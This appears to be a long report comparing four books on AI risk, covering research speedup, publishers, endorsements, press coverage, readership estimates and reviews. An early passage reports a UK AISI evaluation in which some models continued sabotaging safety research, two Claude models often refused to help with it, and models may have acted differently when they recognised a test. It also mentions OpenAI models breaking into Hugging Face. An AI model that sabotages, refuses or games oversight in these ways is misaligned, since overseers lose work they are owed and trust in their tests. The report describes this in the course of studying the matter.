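These figures don't show how much faster the research as a whole has become. OpenAI says many of its staff have the impression that AI tools are meaningfully speeding up the research. But it also says AI research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measurements of code and experiments.

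For example, suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 64 days, so the research is only about 1.6 times as fast.

The intelligence explosion that Good described also requires AI to come up with the ideas that lead to better AI. OpenAI's figures don't settle whether it can, because the agents were working on tasks people had given them. A more direct test would be to ask a model to invent a training method as good as one that people had developed recently and that the model hadn't seen.

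AI is already helping to build its successors, as Good and Barrat expected, but OpenAI's figures give no sign of the pace Barrat described, with intelligence doubling every few days or months. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate in seven months, but a rate of 46% can double only once more. Progress could still become much faster later.

Faster research doesn't by itself mean that people are losing control. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and decide whether to release a system. The speed of research matters most to McKee's argument, because one of the three things he thinks must go wrong is that events move too fast for people to respond. It also matters to Lovely's argument. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers and hoped for a slowdown, while the company kept its target for an automated researcher. A firm that wants to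 slow down can still keep going if it expects its rivals to do the same.

OpenAI hopes an automated researcher could also help solve alignment, but people would then have to trust it not to undermine the work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed case, although two Claude models often refused to help with the research. In later tests, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, continued with sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 didn't appear to share the problem, but the testers couldn't rule out that models were behaving differently because they recognised the test.

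## Who published the books, and how many people read them?

Of the four books, McKee's was self-published, Yampolskiy's came from an academic press, Barrat's from a large trade publisher, which sells to general readers through bookshops, and Lovely's from a small political press working with a magazine. McKee and Lovely both count on readers to press governments to act, so the number of readers matters to their plans.

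| Book | Publisher | Publication date | Formats and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKee, *Uncontrollable* | Apparently self-published | November 17, 2023 | Paperback $11.99, e-book $9.99, audiobook |
| Yampolskiy, *AI* | CRC Press | February 23, 2024 | Hardcover, paperback $39.99, e-book £33.99 |
| Barrat, *The Intelligence Explosion* | St. Martin's Press | September 2, 2025 | Hardcover $30, e-book |
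| Lovely, *Obsolete* | OR Books with *The Nation* | September 29, 2026 | Paperback $22.95, e-book $9.99, audiobook |

### Routes into print

McKee almost certainly published *Uncontrollable* himself. He owns the copyright in both the text and the audiobook, which he also narrates. The paperback's ISBN, 9798867001063, starts with 979-8, as do the free ISBNs Amazon gives to authors who self-publish through it. In his launch post, *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk*, he directed readers to Amazon and mentioned no publisher.

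While McKee was still writing his book, he explained how to find a publisher to another would-be author on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. He said that an author typically needs an agent to get a publisher, and usually needs a one-page pitch, a writing sample and perhaps an outline to get an agent. If no agent is interested, he said, writing the book anyway is a risk for anyone who wants a publisher. He didn't say whether he had approached agents himself.

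McKee also wanted to publish quickly. He told the forum he hoped to have the book out within six months, or three if he could. Trade publishers often take a year or more to turn a finished manuscript into a book. McKee published *Uncontrollable* less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

Lovely had to wait much longer. Tomlinsons, a book supplier, once listed *Obsolete* for October 2, 2025, with the subtitle "Power, Profit, and the Race for Machine Superintelligence". In April 2026, OR Books was taking preorders at $18.70, a 15% discount. Retailers still disagree about the general release date. Most American retailers list September 29, but The Book Company lists September 15, and Hatchards, a London bookshop, lists October 29. The delay helped Lovely, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and he could write about it for *TIME* while promoting the book.

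Barrat's book came out on September 2, 2025. NetGalley, a website where publishers offer free advance copies to reviewers and librarians, archived its listing on September 9. The book came out later in New Zealand, where the retailer The Nile gives the date as December 29.

Yampolskiy's book is the most expensive by a wide margin. The paperback costs more than three times as much as McKee's, and the e-book is hardly cheaper, at £33.99 from Apple. Academic publishers often set prices with university libraries in mind. The American bookseller Porchlight has the paperback printed to order and warns that delivery can take up to six weeks, so shoppers are unlikely to come across it on display in a bookshop. Yet Routledge, which belongs to the same company as CRC Press, recommends the book to enthusiasts as well as experts and promises "minimal technical jargon".

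### What each publisher would have checked

An academic publisher normally sends a proposal, and sometimes the manuscript, to a few specialists, who judge whether the book is sound enough to publish and whether it would sell. They rarely check it line by line, as a mathematics journal's referees try to check a proof. Yampolskiy had already published his main argument as a journal article, so referees had probably read that part.

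Yampolskiy's book may have had little copy-editing. A reader on the book-review site Goodreads found several typos and wondered why a sole author kept writing "we". Scientists often use "we" even in papers they write alone, so it is probably left over from the papers he reused.

At a trade publisher such as St. Martin's, an editor works on structure and style, a copy editor looks for slips and inconsistencies, and a lawyer may read anything that could provoke a lawsuit. American trade publishers generally leave fact-checking to the author, who has to hire someone to do it, and they don't usually ask scientists to review the manuscript. A small press tends to do the same work with fewer people. Nobody has to check a self-published book, so its accuracy depends on the author and any friends or experts the author asks to read it.

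An academic press is therefore the most likely of these publishers to ask a specialist's opinion, but the specialist may recommend a book without testing its argument. Yampolskiy's book was published even though it moves from "no guarantee of safety" to "uncontrollable".

### The same names on the back covers

Publishers also collect praise from well-known people, and the praise for three of these books overlaps a good deal. Tegmark recommends all three. He calls McKee's book "captivating" and its subject "the most important issue of our time". He also calls Yampolskiy's book "captivating", and its subject "the most pressing issue of our time". He calls Barrat's book a "riveting page-turner".

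Yampolskiy endorsed both McKee's and Barrat's books. Speaking "as an AI safety researcher", he said Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* gives a "rigorous and systematic assessment" of how advanced AI could help or harm people. Barrat, in turn, calls Yampolskiy's book a must-read and praises its "clear and sometimes wry prose".

Barrat uses ideas from some of his other endorsers. Much of his book's case relies on Omohundro's argument about basic AI drives, and the phrase "chastening accident" comes from Wallach. Another endorser, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, set up the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others. McKee and Yampolskiy have both given interviews on the institute's podcast.

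Two blurbs for Barrat's book contain mild disagreement. Omohundro writes that he believes the problems in the book have solutions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting that today's methods will lead to AGI, agrees with Barrat that people are not prepared but says AGI may be years or even decades away. That timeline is hard to reconcile with Barrat's talk of intelligence doubling every few days or months.

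Lovely's supporters come mostly from other circles. The book's website quotes Krystal Ball, co-host of the political show *Breaking Points*; Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety bill; and Acemoğlu, whom Lovely interviewed. Greg Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, calls *Obsolete* "easily the most important book in the world right now".

Endorsements are weak evidence that a book is right, because authors and publishers ask people who are likely to approve and don't print unfavorable replies. When the same few people recommend several books, their praise is also weaker evidence about any one of them. Three blurbs from Tegmark, for example, mainly show that he wants the public to worry about AI.

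### One press release, several headlines

In February 2024 Taylor & Francis, which owns CRC Press, announced Yampolskiy's book in a press release titled *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*. SciTechDaily ran the release on February 11 as *Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, with the publisher in the byline. Neuroscience News also credited the publisher for its article, *Can AI Be Controlled?* Newsweek quoted the release at length, and Space Daily and its sister site Space War carried the same rewritten version of it.

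Most of what the five outlets printed came from one release by the company selling the book, but someone who saw all five articles might have thought that five newsrooms had looked into the matter. The release also made the book sound like a new discovery, although Yampolskiy had drafted the main argument in 2020. The release's headline refers to an "extensive survey", and Space Daily lists the book at the end of its article as a "Research Report".

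Courthouse News did some of its own reporting and emailed Yampolskiy questions. When asked how the technology would turn catastrophic, he replied that this wasn't guaranteed "but very likely", because most non-human agents would not share our values by default. A hasty reader of the release could miss the difference between a very likely catastrophe and a guaranteed one.

McKee had nothing like this, though Doppler Online, a local news site in Ontario, did announce his book in *New beginner-friendly book on AI risk and safety*.

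Lovely has had more attention from journalists than McKee, but not all of his publicity is independent coverage of the book. The book's website displays the logos of twelve outlets under the words "As seen in". Lovely wrote the pieces for *The Guardian* and *TIME* himself, and *The Nation* co-published the book and held an online event for it. The articles in Bloomberg and *MIT Technology Review* date from 2025, before the book was out. Conti, who provided the enthusiastic blurb, wrote the ones in *Compact* and *The Free Press*. The other five outlets are *The Atlantic*, Vox, *Jacobin*, *Breaking Points* and Novara Media, which is good coverage for a first book from a small press.

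### What Goodreads can and can't show

Publishers rarely release sales figures, and neither OR Books nor Routledge gives any on its page for the book. Goodreads offers a rough substitute, since its members can rate a book, review it or add it to a list of books they want to read.

| Book | Date of count | Months since publication | Ratings | Reviews | Want to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKee | April 2025 | 17 | 52 | 23 | 113 |
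| Yampolskiy | March 2026 | 25 | 47 | 7 | 590 |
| Barrat | March 2026 | 6 | 148 | 43 | 4,869 |

McKee had 60 ratings and 24 reviews by July 2025, so the book was still finding a few new readers.

Barrat's book received almost three times as many ratings as either of the others, and in far less time. Some of this is due to free copies, since people who get a book free in exchange for a review are much more likely to leave one than people who buy it. NetGalley, which distributes free review copies, shows 39 ratings from its members. If all of them also rated the book on Goodreads, they would account for about a quarter of its ratings there. At least four of its Goodreads reviews date from August 2025, before the book was on sale.

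Not all readers finish the book. One reviewer gave up a tenth of the way through an advance copy from St. Martin's.

The want-to-read numbers are even less reliable, because adding a book to the list takes one click. Barrat's book has 33 want-to-read listings for every rating, Yampolskiy's about 13 and McKee's only two. Goodreads also adds a book to the list of everyone who enters a giveaway for it, so a publisher can raise the number by offering free copies. Barrat's 4,869 listings are better evidence of how many people heard about his book than of how many read it.

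McKee's numbers have a different bias. Almost half the people who rated his book also wrote a review, and at least six of the reviews appeared within three weeks of publication. One reviewer calls him a friend, another got a free audiobook from him, and a reviewer on Audible's Canadian site describes him as a mentor. Most new authors get their first reviews this way, and the reviews may be sincere. But friends are more likely than strangers to leave a rating, so McKee may have fewer readers per rating than Barrat.

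We can estimate readership very roughly by guessing what share of readers leave a rating. If one in ten does, McKee's 60 ratings mean 600 readers, Yampolskiy's 47 mean 470 and Barrat's 148 mean 1,480. If one in fifty does, the figures are 3,000, 2,350 and 7,400. The true share could be outside this range, and it surely differs between books, partly because some kinds of readers, such as a student who reads two chapters of Yampolskiy through a university library, will probably never leave a rating.

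### Number one in what?

The descriptions of *Uncontrollable* on Amazon and Audible begin with the words "#1 best seller Amazon.ca", but give no date or category. Amazon ranks books in thousands of categories, many of them narrow, and updates the rankings often. If the top book in a narrow computer science category normally sells five copies a day in Canada, a new book could overtake it when the author's friends buy ten copies in one afternoon. McKee's claim may well be true, but it could be based on a single day's sales.

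Newspaper bestseller lists are harder to get onto, because they usually compare a full week's sales across a much broader range of books. They also have rules about bulk buying. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, Lovely told supporters that group orders are great for distribution but generally don't count towards the rankings, so individual preorders would help him most. His publisher still offered discounts off the original $22 price of 20% for 5 to 49 copies, 30% for 50 to 99 and 40% for 100 or more.

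### Libraries and free copies

A Canadian courthouse library has a copy of Yampolskiy's book, and the Technical University of Munich offers it as an e-book from ProQuest, a company that supplies universities. Universities often buy e-books in large packages, so the university may not have chosen this one individually. One reader reported that there seemed to be no copy in any public library in Indiana, which is across the river from the university where Yampolskiy teaches.

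Supporters of Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable* gave copies away. In *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee*, Colbourn offered to order a copy on Amazon for anyone who sent him an address, and to pay for more copies for local groups to hand out. In January 2024 he arranged for an organisation called Impact Books to take over the orders. He didn't say how many copies were given away. When an Australian organiser asked about a bulk discount under McKee's launch post, McKee replied that there might be one.

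Colbourn wanted the copies to go to people who were new to the subject, but he made the offer on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers had been discussing AI risk for years. He relied on them to pass the book on to friends and relatives. A free copy given to a curious relative may have more effect than one sold to somebody who already agrees with McKee, but the relative may not read it.

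A translation suggests that a foreign publisher expected readers. OR Books says Lovely's work has appeared in five languages, but it said so before *Obsolete* came out, so it must have meant his journalism.

### Podcasts

Yampolskiy has reached by far the largest audiences through interviews. He has appeared on Joe Rogan's and Lex Fridman's podcasts, which each have millions of YouTube subscribers. Two Goodreads reviewers of his book mention these appearances. One had never heard of him before the Rogan interview and was persuaded enough by his confidence to read the book, and the other had admired him on Fridman's show.

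At least five of the seven reviews date from October 2025 or later, more than a year and a half after the book came out. Interviews may have helped bring in these later reviews, as may growing interest in the subject after Yudkowsky and Soares published their bestseller that September.

An interview can get many views and still produce few readers. Suppose it gets a million views. If a tenth of them come from people who watch most of it, one in a hundred of those people buys the book, and half the buyers finish it, the interview has produced 500 readers. These percentages are guesses, but they show how an author can be famous on YouTube and have only 47 ratings on Goodreads. A three-hour interview also covers much of the book's argument, so somebody who has just heard Yampolskiy argue that control is impossible may feel no need to pay $39.99 to read it.

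McKee gave interviews to smaller, more specialised shows. He appeared on Clearer Thinking three weeks after his book was published, and also on London Futurists and the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Many of their listeners were probably already interested in AI or the future.

### Why didn't more people read McKee?

In September 2025, during an online argument about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, McKee gave three reasons in *Darren McKee's Shortform* why *Uncontrollable* hadn't reached more people: he had no name recognition, no large existing following and no institutional support. He added that the people who did read it seemed to like it a lot. Those who disliked it would have been less likely to tell him.

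The bestseller had all three advantages. Yudkowsky was the best-known pessimist in the field, and he and Soares had an institute behind them. McKee guessed that their community could largely account for 6,000 to 8,000 sales, partly by paying for book groups, and that the institute's promotion would also help. Even if only one reader in fifty leaves a rating, McKee's own book would have had about 3,000 readers, half the lower figure, and Barrat's would have had roughly as many as McKee thought organised supporters could supply alone.

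Barrat's record is consistent with the claim about institutional support. His publisher, St. Martin's, could send advance copies to dozens of reviewers and get the hardcover into shops on the other side of the world. His name probably mattered less. One five-star review on Goodreads calls him "Barnett" throughout. But he had already published a well-known book on the subject in 2013, so we can't separate the effect of his publisher from that of his reputation.

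Yampolskiy was much better known than McKee, and his publisher got him into *Newsweek*, but his book had fewer ratings after 25 months than McKee's had after 17. The likely reasons are its price, slow delivery and academic style. Institutional support seems to help sell a book to general readers mainly when the institution regularly sells to them.

McKee had some following through his podcast, *The Reality Check*, though he was fair to say that he lacked a larger one. A long-running show can reach 4.5 million downloads with a modest audience. If his show had put out 500 episodes, the average would be 9,000 downloads each, and if one listener in a hundred bought the book, McKee would have sold 90 copies to them.

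People inside the field also overlooked the book, including Buck, who hadn't read it when he reviewed the bestseller. McKee's explanation fits this case better than the alternative, that people tried the book and didn't like it. Timing may also have mattered, because AI was in the news far more by late 2025 than when McKee published.

Like McKee, Lovely is a first-time author without a large publisher, but he has years of contacts in journalism and a magazine as a partner. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, he says his wildest dream is that the book will do for AI what *Silent Spring* did for environmentalism and *Unsafe at Any Speed* did for consumer safety. Both books helped bring about new laws in the United States.

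A book can have that kind of influence without many readers if it reaches the right people. McKee wrote for readers with no background in science partly because many people with influence have none. He worried that the bestseller might "get the sales but it's the wrong book", leaving its buyers less informed and less engaged than a better introduction would have. Lovely's readers include Bores, the legislator behind the RAISE Act, who calls *Obsolete* "a masterpiece" and recommends it to anyone who wants to know "how we actually win".

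## How did reviewers judge the books' rigour?

Few people have reviewed these books independently, and only two reviewers looked closely at an author's argument. Kirkus and Publishers Weekly, American magazines that review books before publication for shops and libraries, both covered Barrat's. The Charlatan, Carleton University's student newspaper, and the blogger Peter McCluskey reviewed McKee's. Publishers Weekly also reviewed Lovely's, as did Christopher Webb in Jacobin. A web search finds no reviews of Yampolskiy's book in academic journals.

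### What counts as a review

Much of the coverage of these books did not come from independent reviewers, meaning people who read the book, gain nothing from its success and are free to call it bad. Neuroscience News took its article from the publisher and told readers that Yampolskiy "reveals a lack of evidence" that AI can be safely controlled, without examining whether the evidence is lacking. The reporter for Courthouse News contacted Yampolskiy but reported his warning that "apocalypse awaits" as news, without assessing the book.

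We can't infer anything about the quality of Yampolskiy's book from the lack of journal reviews. Academic journals review only a small share of new books, often years after publication, and keep many reviews behind paywalls. Specialists may have read the book and admired or dismissed it without writing about it.

Interviews are also a poor substitute for reviews. In an introduction to a Vox interview, Marina Bolotnikova called Lovely "one of the smartest thinkers there is" on how to think about AI's risks, and the website for *Obsolete* quotes her next to its endorsements. She was praising the author rather than the book, and journalists usually interview people they already find worth hearing. The *Atlantic* article behind another logo on the website is called "Data Centers Are a Distraction" and, judging by its title, doesn't seem to be a book review either.

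Science, Technology and the Future, the website of the futurologist Adam Ford, carries a review of Barrat's book that is probably closer to an endorsement. Ford's blurb for the book calls it "a wake-up call we can't afford to ignore", and the review opens in nearly the same words, which suggests that he wrote both.

Lovely jokes about reviewer bias in *Help me launch Obsolete*, where he reports the approval of an "unbiased panel of early reviewers (i.e. people I know)". He also quotes a sceptical friend who felt drawn into a vision they had avoided thinking about for years. A sceptic's change of mind is better evidence than a supporter's approval, but Lovely chose which friend to quote. The friend was also describing how it felt to read the book, and a badly argued book can produce the same feeling.

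The endorsements for Barrat's book shorten a Kirkus review in a misleading way. The reviewer wrote, "Agree or disagree, this thought-provoking introduction will add context", but the endorsement leaves out "Agree or disagree", so a recommendation to readers on both sides reads like plain praise.

OR Books similarly quotes the Publishers Weekly review of *Obsolete* with two omissions. The reviewer calls it a "disquieting debut" with "enough evidence to make even enthusiastic AI boosters want to burn their electronics". The omitted words may be harmless summary, or they may include a complaint. A publicist could have accurately quoted "an alarming horror story" from the same magazine's review of Barrat's book and left out the much less flattering sentence that followed.

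The *San Francisco Chronicle* also covered Barrat's book, in a September 2, 2025 article by Kevin Canfield about two new books that "foretell doom".

| Book | Reviewer | Known tie to the author or AI safety | What the reviewer mainly judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKee | The Charlatan | McKee gave a talk at the university | Clarity | Easy to read, sometimes repetitive |
| McKee | McCluskey, on his blog | Has followed AI risk for years | Argument and policies | Best introduction for beginners, but overconfident |
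| Barrat | Kirkus | None | Notes, usefulness to newcomers | Gripping introduction |
| Barrat | Publishers Weekly | None | Fairness, persuasiveness | More frightening than convincing |
| Lovely | Webb, in Jacobin | Lovely writes for the magazine | Political argument | Useful, with sensible proposals |
| Lovely | Publishers Weekly, as quoted by OR Books | None | Evidence | Disquieting, with strong evidence |

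### Clear, well sourced, fair or right?

These reviewers judged rigour by different standards. For McKee's 10% chance of human extinction, a reviewer interested in clarity would ask whether a newcomer could understand the figure, and one interested in sources would look for a note citing the survey behind it. One interested in fairness would check whether McKee tells readers that many researchers gave lower figures. None of them would have to ask whether the figure, if correct, justifies the policies he recommends, so a book could satisfy all three and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow.

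The reviewer for The Charlatan mostly judged clarity. He or she praised McKee's "smooth and comprehensible writing" and said he explains many terms without oversimplifying them. The only complaint was that the "key messages" at the end of each chapter make the book repetitive. The reviewer took the 10% figure for granted and asked whether AI's benefits are worth such a risk.

This reviewer seems to be the kind of beginner McKee was writing for, so the praise for his clarity matters. But some of the explanations seem not to have worked. The reviewer isn't sure whether McKee calls superintelligence "our final invention" because it will be humanity's greatest or because it will end humanity. The phrase echoes I. J. Good, who meant that such a machine would do all the inventing from then on. The reviewer also says the book explains artificial neural networks thoroughly, but then wrongly describes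 them as imitating the body.

Perhaps the student was writing in a hurry. But people often find an explanation clear and still misunderstand it, so a better test of McKee's clarity would be to ask beginners to explain neural networks after reading his explanation.

The Kirkus reviewer pays more attention to sources, and says Barrat's "plentiful notes" make the book valuable to anyone who wants to explore the subject further. Notes help readers check an author's facts more than the author's inferences. A note could confirm Barrat's figure for technology jobs lost in 2023, for example, but not that AI caused the losses.

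The same reviewer mentions the book's "chilling" comparison between releasing open-source AI code and publishing the plans for a nuclear bomb, but doesn't ask whether it is a good one. Somebody with plans for a bomb still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard closely. Somebody who downloads a complete AI model needs only enough computer chips to run it, so AI is easier to spread. But the comparison assumes an answer to the question the book is supposed to settle, since people disagree about how much harm a freely available AI model could do, while nobody disputes what a nuclear bomb does to a city.

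The Publishers Weekly reviewer cared more about fairness, complaining that Barrat "doesn't include much in the way of alternative perspectives". The review is only about 200 words long, and the reviewer doesn't name any missing perspectives. The reviewer does mention that Barrat quotes Nate Soares, who fears that his friends' children will never grow up. Barrat himself doesn't "think we're going to make it", so quoting Soares doesn't add an opposing view.

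The reviewer makes at least one technical slip, writing that Barrat grants that "language learning machines are transparent", although a few sentences earlier the reviewer has him saying that companies can't fully understand their systems. The reviewer presumably meant large language models, which Barrat usually complains are not transparent. The review is therefore an unreliable source on how AI works, but a reader needs no technical knowledge to notice that an author rarely lets his opponents speak.

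Publishers Weekly reviewed Lovely's book more favourably, at least in the passages his publisher quotes, and mentioned his evidence. This may be because Lovely gives more space to opposing views. Webb says Lovely spends a considerable part of the book on the arguments of the other camps in the debate. But the magazine doesn't sign its reviews, so the two books may have gone to reviewers with different tastes.

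### Who tested an argument?

McCluskey and Webb examined the reasoning in the books they reviewed more thoroughly than the other reviewers did. McCluskey's objections to McKee range from an outdated example about surgery to a missing step between misalignment and extinction. He also considers how strong the argument has to be, writing that McKee's explanation of why people will hand control to machines "isn't quite conclusive, but it's more than sufficient to create a presumption of danger".

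A presumption is something we accept until somebody gives a good reason not to. That standard suits McKee, who says only that the danger is serious enough to act on. Yampolskiy's claim that controlling superintelligence is impossible needs much stronger support. A reviewer who demanded a mathematical proof from *Uncontrollable* would fault it for not proving something McKee never claimed.

McCluskey also adds arguments of his own, which help to show whether McKee's case is sound. He says armies will be tempted to remove people from their decisions because a slower, human-supervised army would lose to an automated one. He also argues that someone who expects to die within a few years might accept large risks for even a 1% chance that AI could add centuries to their life. In both cases people would give up control for reasons that make sense to them, much as McKee says they do with their phones.

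McCluskey is more doubtful about McKee's timing. After *Uncontrollable* came out, the leading AI companies grew more confident that they would have superintelligence within five years. McCluskey asks whether the companies' leaders know more than other experts or whether optimists are more likely to end up running such companies. The leaders' confidence supports McKee's early date if they know more, but it is weak evidence if they were optimists to begin with.

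Webb examines Lovely's claim that a tiny group of people is trying to make everyone else obsolete. He admits in Jacobin that this may sound "tendentious at best" and at worst like political paranoia, but he defends it with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. He concludes that the company is trying to "turn capital into labor", meaning that an employer who needed more work done could buy more machines instead of hiring more people.

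That is a fair defence, though it goes a little beyond the charter. A company that builds a translator better than any human may not want human translators to lose their jobs, even if it knows that many will. Whether the company wants this hardly matters to the translators, who would be out of work either way, but it matters more to someone trying to change the company's mind. A company that sees unemployment as an unfortunate side effect might agree to limits that a company aiming for it would reject.

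Webb says Lovely dismantles his opponents' arguments "very successfully in most cases", but Webb himself dismisses one of them too quickly. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that every delay in building AGI causes deaths that medical breakthroughs would have prevented, and Webb calls this dubious without explaining why. If AGI would cure diseases, people would die because of a delay, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many people AGI might otherwise kill. The same comparison applies to Lovely's own proposal to stop building AGI.

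Webb gives more attention to the strange political alliances over AI. Lovely notes that Elon Musk has sided with a large trade union against Nancy Pelosi and Andreessen, and that Steve Bannon has agreed with Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security advisor. People who think AGI is impossible sometimes side with those who want it quickly, because both groups think hypothetical catastrophes should not shape present policy. This helps readers see why Lovely wanted a position of his own, but a shared political interest is not evidence that either side is right about the technology.

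Nobody seems to have reviewed Yampolskiy's book for rigour. Commenters on an online summary of his earlier article examined his central argument most closely, and found both faults and useful material in it. They did not assess the book's other chapters, such as those on consciousness and legal personhood.

### Were sympathetic reviewers more lenient?

McCluskey criticised McKee's book even though he agreed with its basic message. Before reading it, he put the chance of human extinction this century at 15%. He recommended the book warmly, but he spent most of the review on complaints and finished slightly less worried about extinction than before.

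He doesn't approve of every book that warns about AI, either. In 2014 he criticized Barrat's *Our Final Invention* for neglecting the reasons many experts disagreed. The reviewer for Scientific American liked the book much better and wrote that it "does an excellent job" of explaining the technical details. That reviewer disclosed knowing Barrat and receiving a free copy. Reviewers routinely get free copies, so the friendship is the more likely source of any bias. But one reviewer was judging how the book treats its critics and the other how well it explains AI, so both could be right.

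Webb's case is less clear. Lovely has written for *Jacobin*, including the cover story "Can Humanity Survive AI?", which his OR Books author page lists among his best-known work. The magazine's website at one point credited Lovely with the review of his own book. This was presumably a mistake, since the book's website credits Webb and the review discusses Lovely in the third person. An editor may hesitate to print a harsh review of a regular contributor's book, though nothing in Webb's review shows that this happened. Lovely's complaints about concentrated wealth would also have appealed to many writers at a socialist magazine even if they had never heard of him.

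Reviewers without a known tie weren't consistently strict either. Kirkus liked Barrat's book and Publishers Weekly didn't. Half a dozen reviews are far too few to show whether sympathy makes a difference, especially since the three books they cover may differ in quality.

Reviewers' sympathy is also hard to separate from their knowledge. Because McCluskey had once worried about the same problem, he noticed that the surgery example was out of date, which a general reviewer would probably have missed. But he was already familiar with nearly everything in McKee's book, so he is less able than a student journalist to judge whether a beginner could follow it.

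Knowledgeable sympathisers can also share an author's assumptions. Lovely's "critics" include the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote a well-known paper calling language models "stochastic parrots". Someone with Bender's views would first ask whether anyone can build superintelligence, whereas McCluskey mainly asks when it will arrive and what it will do. None of the named reviewers writes from Bender's position, so the books have had little scrutiny from the people most likely to reject their starting point.

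### "Rigorous and systematic"

The sharpest disagreement is over Barrat's book. Yampolskiy, in his endorsement, calls it a "rigorous and systematic assessment" of advanced AI's promise and dangers. The Publishers Weekly reviewer calls it a cry from the heart that "frightens more than it convinces". The Kirkus reviewer calls it a "passionate" argument and a thought-provoking introduction.

Yampolskiy's opinion is worth taking seriously because he probably knows much more about AI safety than a general reviewer, but he may not be impartial, since he and Barrat have praised each other's books. Neither fact shows whether he is right, so it is better to compare what he says with the book.

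Yampolskiy calls Barrat's book a "comprehensive examination" of AI that improves itself and says that Barrat presents detailed analyses of the technical challenges. Only three of the book's thirteen chapters are about the intelligence explosion, which is sensible for a book aimed at the general public, but Yampolskiy's description would better suit a technical study of self-improvement.

The Kirkus reviewer partly supports Yampolskiy's claim that Barrat covers both the promise and the dangers of AI, noting that Barrat acknowledges its benefits for medicine, robotics and scientific research. Publishers Weekly's complaint about missing perspectives may still be right, because an author can agree that AI will help to cure diseases and yet say little about the experts who doubt that it will ever take over the world.

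Another endorser, Steve Omohundro, directly disagrees with Publishers Weekly, writing that Barrat "deftly explores the many perspectives" on AI. Barrat's wide range of well-known interviewees gives this claim some support, but many of them share his fears, and he quotes the sceptic Melanie Mitchell to support his own case. Omohundro also supplied one of the book's main arguments, so he may be less likely than an outsider to notice when nobody in the book challenges it.

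Publishers Weekly quotes Barrat's claim that a superintelligence could be "a million times more intelligent" than people. This claim is the most direct test of whether his book is "rigorous", because a rigorous author would have to explain what it means and defend the assumptions behind Good's argument. Barrat has reported on the subject for years and has many sources, but he hasn't shown that those assumptions hold.

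Yampolskiy was the only endorser to call the book rigorous. Remmelt Ellen, who helped him summarise his controllability article, came close by saying Barrat "makes well-argued cases" for mass unemployment and for machines or their owners deciding people are a waste of resources. Wendell Wallach was more restrained, praising the "snappy writing and entertaining anecdotes". He said Barrat's investigations had led Barrat to conclude the threat was real, which leaves open whether Wallach thinks they prove it.

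Kirkus describes Barrat's book more accurately than Yampolskiy does. Publishers Weekly is probably right that Barrat gives too little space to disagreement, but its reviewer doesn't identify any faulty step in his reasoning. The comment that the book "frightens more than it convinces" describes one reader's reaction and doesn't show that the book is wrong.
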